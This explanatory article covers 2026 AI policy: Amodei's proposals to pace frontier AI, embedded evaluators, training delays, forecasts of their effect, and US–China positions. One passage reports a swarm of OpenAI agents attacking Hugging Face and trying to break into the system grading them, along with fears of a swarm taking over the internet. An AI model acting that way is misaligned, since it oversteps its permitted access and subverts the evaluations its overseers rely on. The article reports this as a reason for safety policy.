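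Anthropic calls resilience a "critical advantage" but does not develop the idea. Because its products may replace workers, it also has an interest in describing job losses as a problem of national stability, which is for governments to solve. The argument is also weak as a defence of workers, because a government can keep order without looking after them.

### How China handles the same fear

China's government has set ambitious targets for adopting AI but also fears unemployment. Under its AI+ plan, officials are to assess the risk to jobs and steer innovation towards areas that create them. In January 2026 the labour ministry said it was preparing policies on AI's effect on employment.

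Chinese employees have some protection that most Americans lack. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised the case of a map-data worker dismissed after his employer automated his job. The company argued that AI was a "major change in objective circumstances", one of the grounds on which Chinese law allows dismissal. The arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful because the company had chosen to adopt the technology. In most American states an employer could have dismissed him without giving a reason. People who argue that protecting workers would let China win the AI race overlook the protections China already has.

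One published case doesn't show how often Chinese workers win. The rule also does little for people who have not been hired yet, because a company that cannot easily dismiss staff can recruit fewer graduates. Young people are also the group in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues found American job losses, and in China they faced a severe job shortage well before AI could explain it.

The Chinese government can also limit public discussion of the problem. When unemployment among people aged 16 to 24 reached a record 21.3% in June 2023, the government stopped publishing the figure. It resumed the following January with a new method that excluded students, and by August 2025 the new rate had reached 18.9%. Suppressing bad news may delay a backlash, but it also deprives officials, companies and students of information they need to respond. American voters can force a change of policy at an election,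 which makes the country's AI plans less predictable but gives politicians an early warning that Chinese leaders may not get.

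## Proposals of autumn 2026 to slow down while staying ahead

On 12 September 2026, less than two months before the elections, Dario Amodei asked the AI industry to slow down. In January he had described a lead over China as a buffer that democracies could use to be more cautious, and he now wanted to start using it. He called this pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, but not stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. By early December Anthropic had postponed one training run by at least six weeks, and Congress had not required any other company to do the same.

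### The September plan

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps, which he thought could overlap:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier developer gives an outside team, such as the testing organisation METR, the kind of access an employee has. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and examines how the company trains its models. Some banks already host government supervisors in a similar way.
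2. Coordination among democracies. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance. They would need the government's help, because some forms of cooperation between competitors are legally risky.
3. Global coordination. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Without the evaluators, no company could tell whether its competitors had slowed down. Anthropic committed to that step alone, and by November it had begun working with evaluators.

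American export controls would stay in place throughout. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) reports Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed further, China would get ahead and take risks that American companies were trying to avoid. If it survived those risks, it could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

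Mok (2026) writes in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay within nine hours. Many of their employees had already gone further. Fist and Khan report in *should we pace ai self improvement* that more than 1,300 people across every American frontier developer had signed a letter asking the government to support an international effort to build the tools that pacing would require.

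### Why Amodei wanted time in 2026 but not in 2023

Two developments changed Amodei's mind. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and tried to break into the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

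When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, Amodei saw no good use for the time. Models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any great extent, and studying them for those dangers seemed to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Models in 2026 do misbehave in these ways, so researchers can examine the failures they want to prevent. Amodei thought "an extra year or two" before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to make their systems behave as intended.

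This is a good answer about laboratory research, but it leaves out the institutions that a slowdown needs. In 2023, governments could have begun hiring inspectors and working out how to verify an agreement, regardless of what models could do at the time. Three years later, the science of verification was still "nascent", according to Scott Singer in Leicht and Singer (2026), *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*

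An extra year or two is also more than the United States can get from its lead alone. If China keeps to its normal speed, each extra month for safety research shortens the lead by a month, so the eight-month lead that the US government estimated in spring would allow eight extra months at most. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei had given the example of using six months of a two-year lead for safety. That would leave a lead of 18 months, compared with two months if the lead started at eight.

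Chip limits could make the American lead last longer. If they held China to 70% of its normal speed, American developers working at half speed could gain 20 months for safety research before China caught up. China could also agree to slow down, which would provide the extra time without reducing the American lead. Amodei asked for both export controls and Chinese cooperation, although the controls make Beijing less likely to cooperate.

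### Agreeing on a pace

Anton Leicht and Scott Singer, who study AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, described what a slowdown would require. Companies would first have to decide whether to limit their models' capabilities, the computing power they use for research, or the share of their computing power that goes to new systems instead of existing customers. They would then need a way to check on each other, and a government willing to make the agreement binding. Leicht warned that if even one major developer refused to take part, the world would face almost as much risk as before.

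Antitrust law is another obstacle. Congress eased it for joint research in 1984, and AI companies have now asked for an exemption for safety. Hanley and Rao call that request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who has long written about technology executives' manifestos, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to Anthropic being the one to call for a slowdown. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. If every company slowed down equally, Anthropic would keep its lead. This is a strong objection to a private agreement between developers, but a weaker one to the law with independent inspectors that Amodei went on to propose, which could bind Anthropic as tightly as its competitors.

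### Washington and Beijing respond

President Trump dismissed the idea within days. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that he called the push a conspiracy that benefited China, while Chinese state media called it an American strategy to contain China. China's foreign ministry called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering". European governments said that halting AI was not an option, though Amodei had not proposed a halt.

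Washington and Beijing each thought the slowdown would favour the other side, and each had some reason to. As Trump said, China would catch up if American companies slowed down alone. But Amodei also wanted to keep denying China advanced chips, so a joint slowdown on his terms could have kept China in second place. Singer thought Beijing's position might change once Chinese companies saw dangerous behaviour in their own models.

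The two governments did agree on one safety measure, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced in September during President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States. Amodei (2026) applauded the hotline and the White House's steps to encourage further cooperation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. If an American company's agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, for example, Washington could use the hotline to explain what had happened before Beijing mistook it for an attack. However, the hotline does not limit what either country builds, and Trump rejected calls to slow AI development. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump sees AI leadership as a contest with China, and that he and his allies consider the safety warnings overblown or self-serving.

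In the United States, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Amodei, it advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators for the whole industry. The accord is voluntary, so a company can remove the evaluators if it finds them inconvenient. The administration had accepted Amodei's plan except for the parts that would reduce the United States' lead.

### Anthropic's measures in November

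Amodei published his second essay on 30 November, after Democrats had won control of the next Congress. He proposed a federal law with five elements:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models. The government could block a release, or a model's use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
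- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors.
- Pacing would apply to the most capable models. Developers could not train or deploy a model beyond certain thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

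Amodei wanted the federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei also backed three bills on chip controls. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answered worries about China by arguing that America has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

Anthropic also took two steps without waiting for a law, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). It delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and he would extend it if necessary. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier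 before using it for research on improving later models.

The delay served partly to preserve the lead, since one of its main purposes was to protect the model's weights from theft. It also set the country back less than it did Anthropic, because other American developers kept working. If Anthropic was a month ahead of its nearest American competitor, for instance, a six-week delay would set the American frontier back by only a month.

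*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, the company could halve its speed and still move as fast as it did in 2025. This is compatible with Amodei's September proposal, in which he wrote that progress would "still seem fast", but it shows how modest a slowdown he had in mind.

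### Why a six-week delay may gain only days

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated how much time these measures would gain. It used a computer model of how AI development speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. Forecasters can add a policy to the model and see how much it delays each milestone. Because the uncertainty is large, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports median estimates.

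| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining, once | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using new models for research | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for automation of nearly all office work |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months for AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for office work |

The forecasters assumed that research would continue during the training delay, which probably explains most of the result. If a company's researchers keep running experiments and finding better methods, a training run that starts six weeks late produces a better model than it would have on the original date. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the resulting delay, but even twice the figure would be less than a week.

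The 14-day wait gains more time because it applies to every new model. Suppose each new model makes research 20% faster. During the wait, researchers continue with the old model, so they lose only the extra speed, which delays them by about 2.3 days. After six such models, the delay adds up to two weeks. The estimates in the table assume that developers keep waiting throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, but Anthropic has promised the wait only as an experiment. Lifland also assumed that the longer wait would apply to every small improvement, an assumption he called generous.

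Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He was measuring its effect on Anthropic's competitive position, while Lifland was measuring its effect on when somebody builds a dangerous system. A six-week delay may lose Anthropic customers and prestige but barely change that date.

The delay would matter more if other companies copied it. Amodei relies on this kind of copying, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for a company near the front, and that being there also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off, because Anthropic's best practices are still far from adequate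 and its competitors race to keep up with its models as well as its safety work.

### The length of the lead and the time safety needs

The disagreement about slowing down is largely about how far ahead the United States is and how long it would take to make very capable AI safe.

| Position | American lead | Time safety needs |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down at home and keep the chip controls (Amodei) | Long enough for reasonable precautions | An extra year or two would help greatly |
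| Pause, then seek a deal with China (AI Futures Project) | Far too short | Many years |
| Do not slow down (Trump and his allies) | Too valuable to give up any of it | Little or none |

The entries for Trump's position are inferences from his dismissal of the risks and his view of AI as a contest. Those for the other two positions are closer to what their supporters have written.

Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland takes him to mean that a slowdown at home would probably be enough, while noting that Amodei never says so outright. Amodei's plan includes global coordination, but he has concentrated on domestic law. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years, even with AI systems helping with the safety research. America's lead is much shorter than that, so an international agreement is probably necessary.

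The AI Futures Project would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the project, has described to Lawfare the agreement it prefers, called Plan A. If the talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, the United States would resume work as slowly as it could without losing and try to slow China down by other means.

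Neither estimate of how much time safety needs was measured, and the choice of policy depends heavily on which is closer to the truth. If safety needs six extra months, an eight-month lead can cover it. If it needs five years, even the favourable case, in which China moves at 0.7 of its normal speed, provides only a third of the time, and only an agreement with Beijing can provide the rest. A failed negotiation would also do less harm than it sounds if safety needs five years, because the lead would have run out long before the safety work was done.

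Trump's position has a different weakness, which is that it implies no lead is ever long enough to justify slowing down for safety. Someone who refuses to give up one month of an eight-month lead has the same reason to refuse with a two-year lead. The position is sound if the dangers are overblown, but otherwise the United States would face them without having slowed down.

Bauschard questions what Amodei means by a Chinese lead, since China could have a slightly better model without being able to use it against American defences, and national power also depends on factories, energy and skilled workers. He also argues that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control yet assumes that Chinese systems would obey Beijing. This criticism is not entirely fair, because Amodei treats loss of control in China and Chinese military dominance as separate dangers. But the danger of losing control would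 give China its own reason to slow down, which makes an agreement more plausible than the language of a race suggests.

A company could also test whether others would join a pause before giving up much of its lead. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one frontier developer stop its capabilities research, move the staff to safety work and products, and resume if nobody else pauses. Even if all American developers paused in this way for three months, an eight-month lead would shrink only to five. Irving acknowledges that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its pause was working, since a competitor might slow down for unrelated reasons, or promise to slow down and not do it.

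Amodei still rejected a pause in his November essay, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that a week later he said he would support a pause if it was global, included China and could be verified. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) adds that he doubted such an agreement would last, and preferred national regulation, chip controls and limits on distillation. Nobody could meet his condition in December 2026 because methods of verification were still at an early stage. Meeting it would first require the tools that the employees' letter had asked governments to develop.
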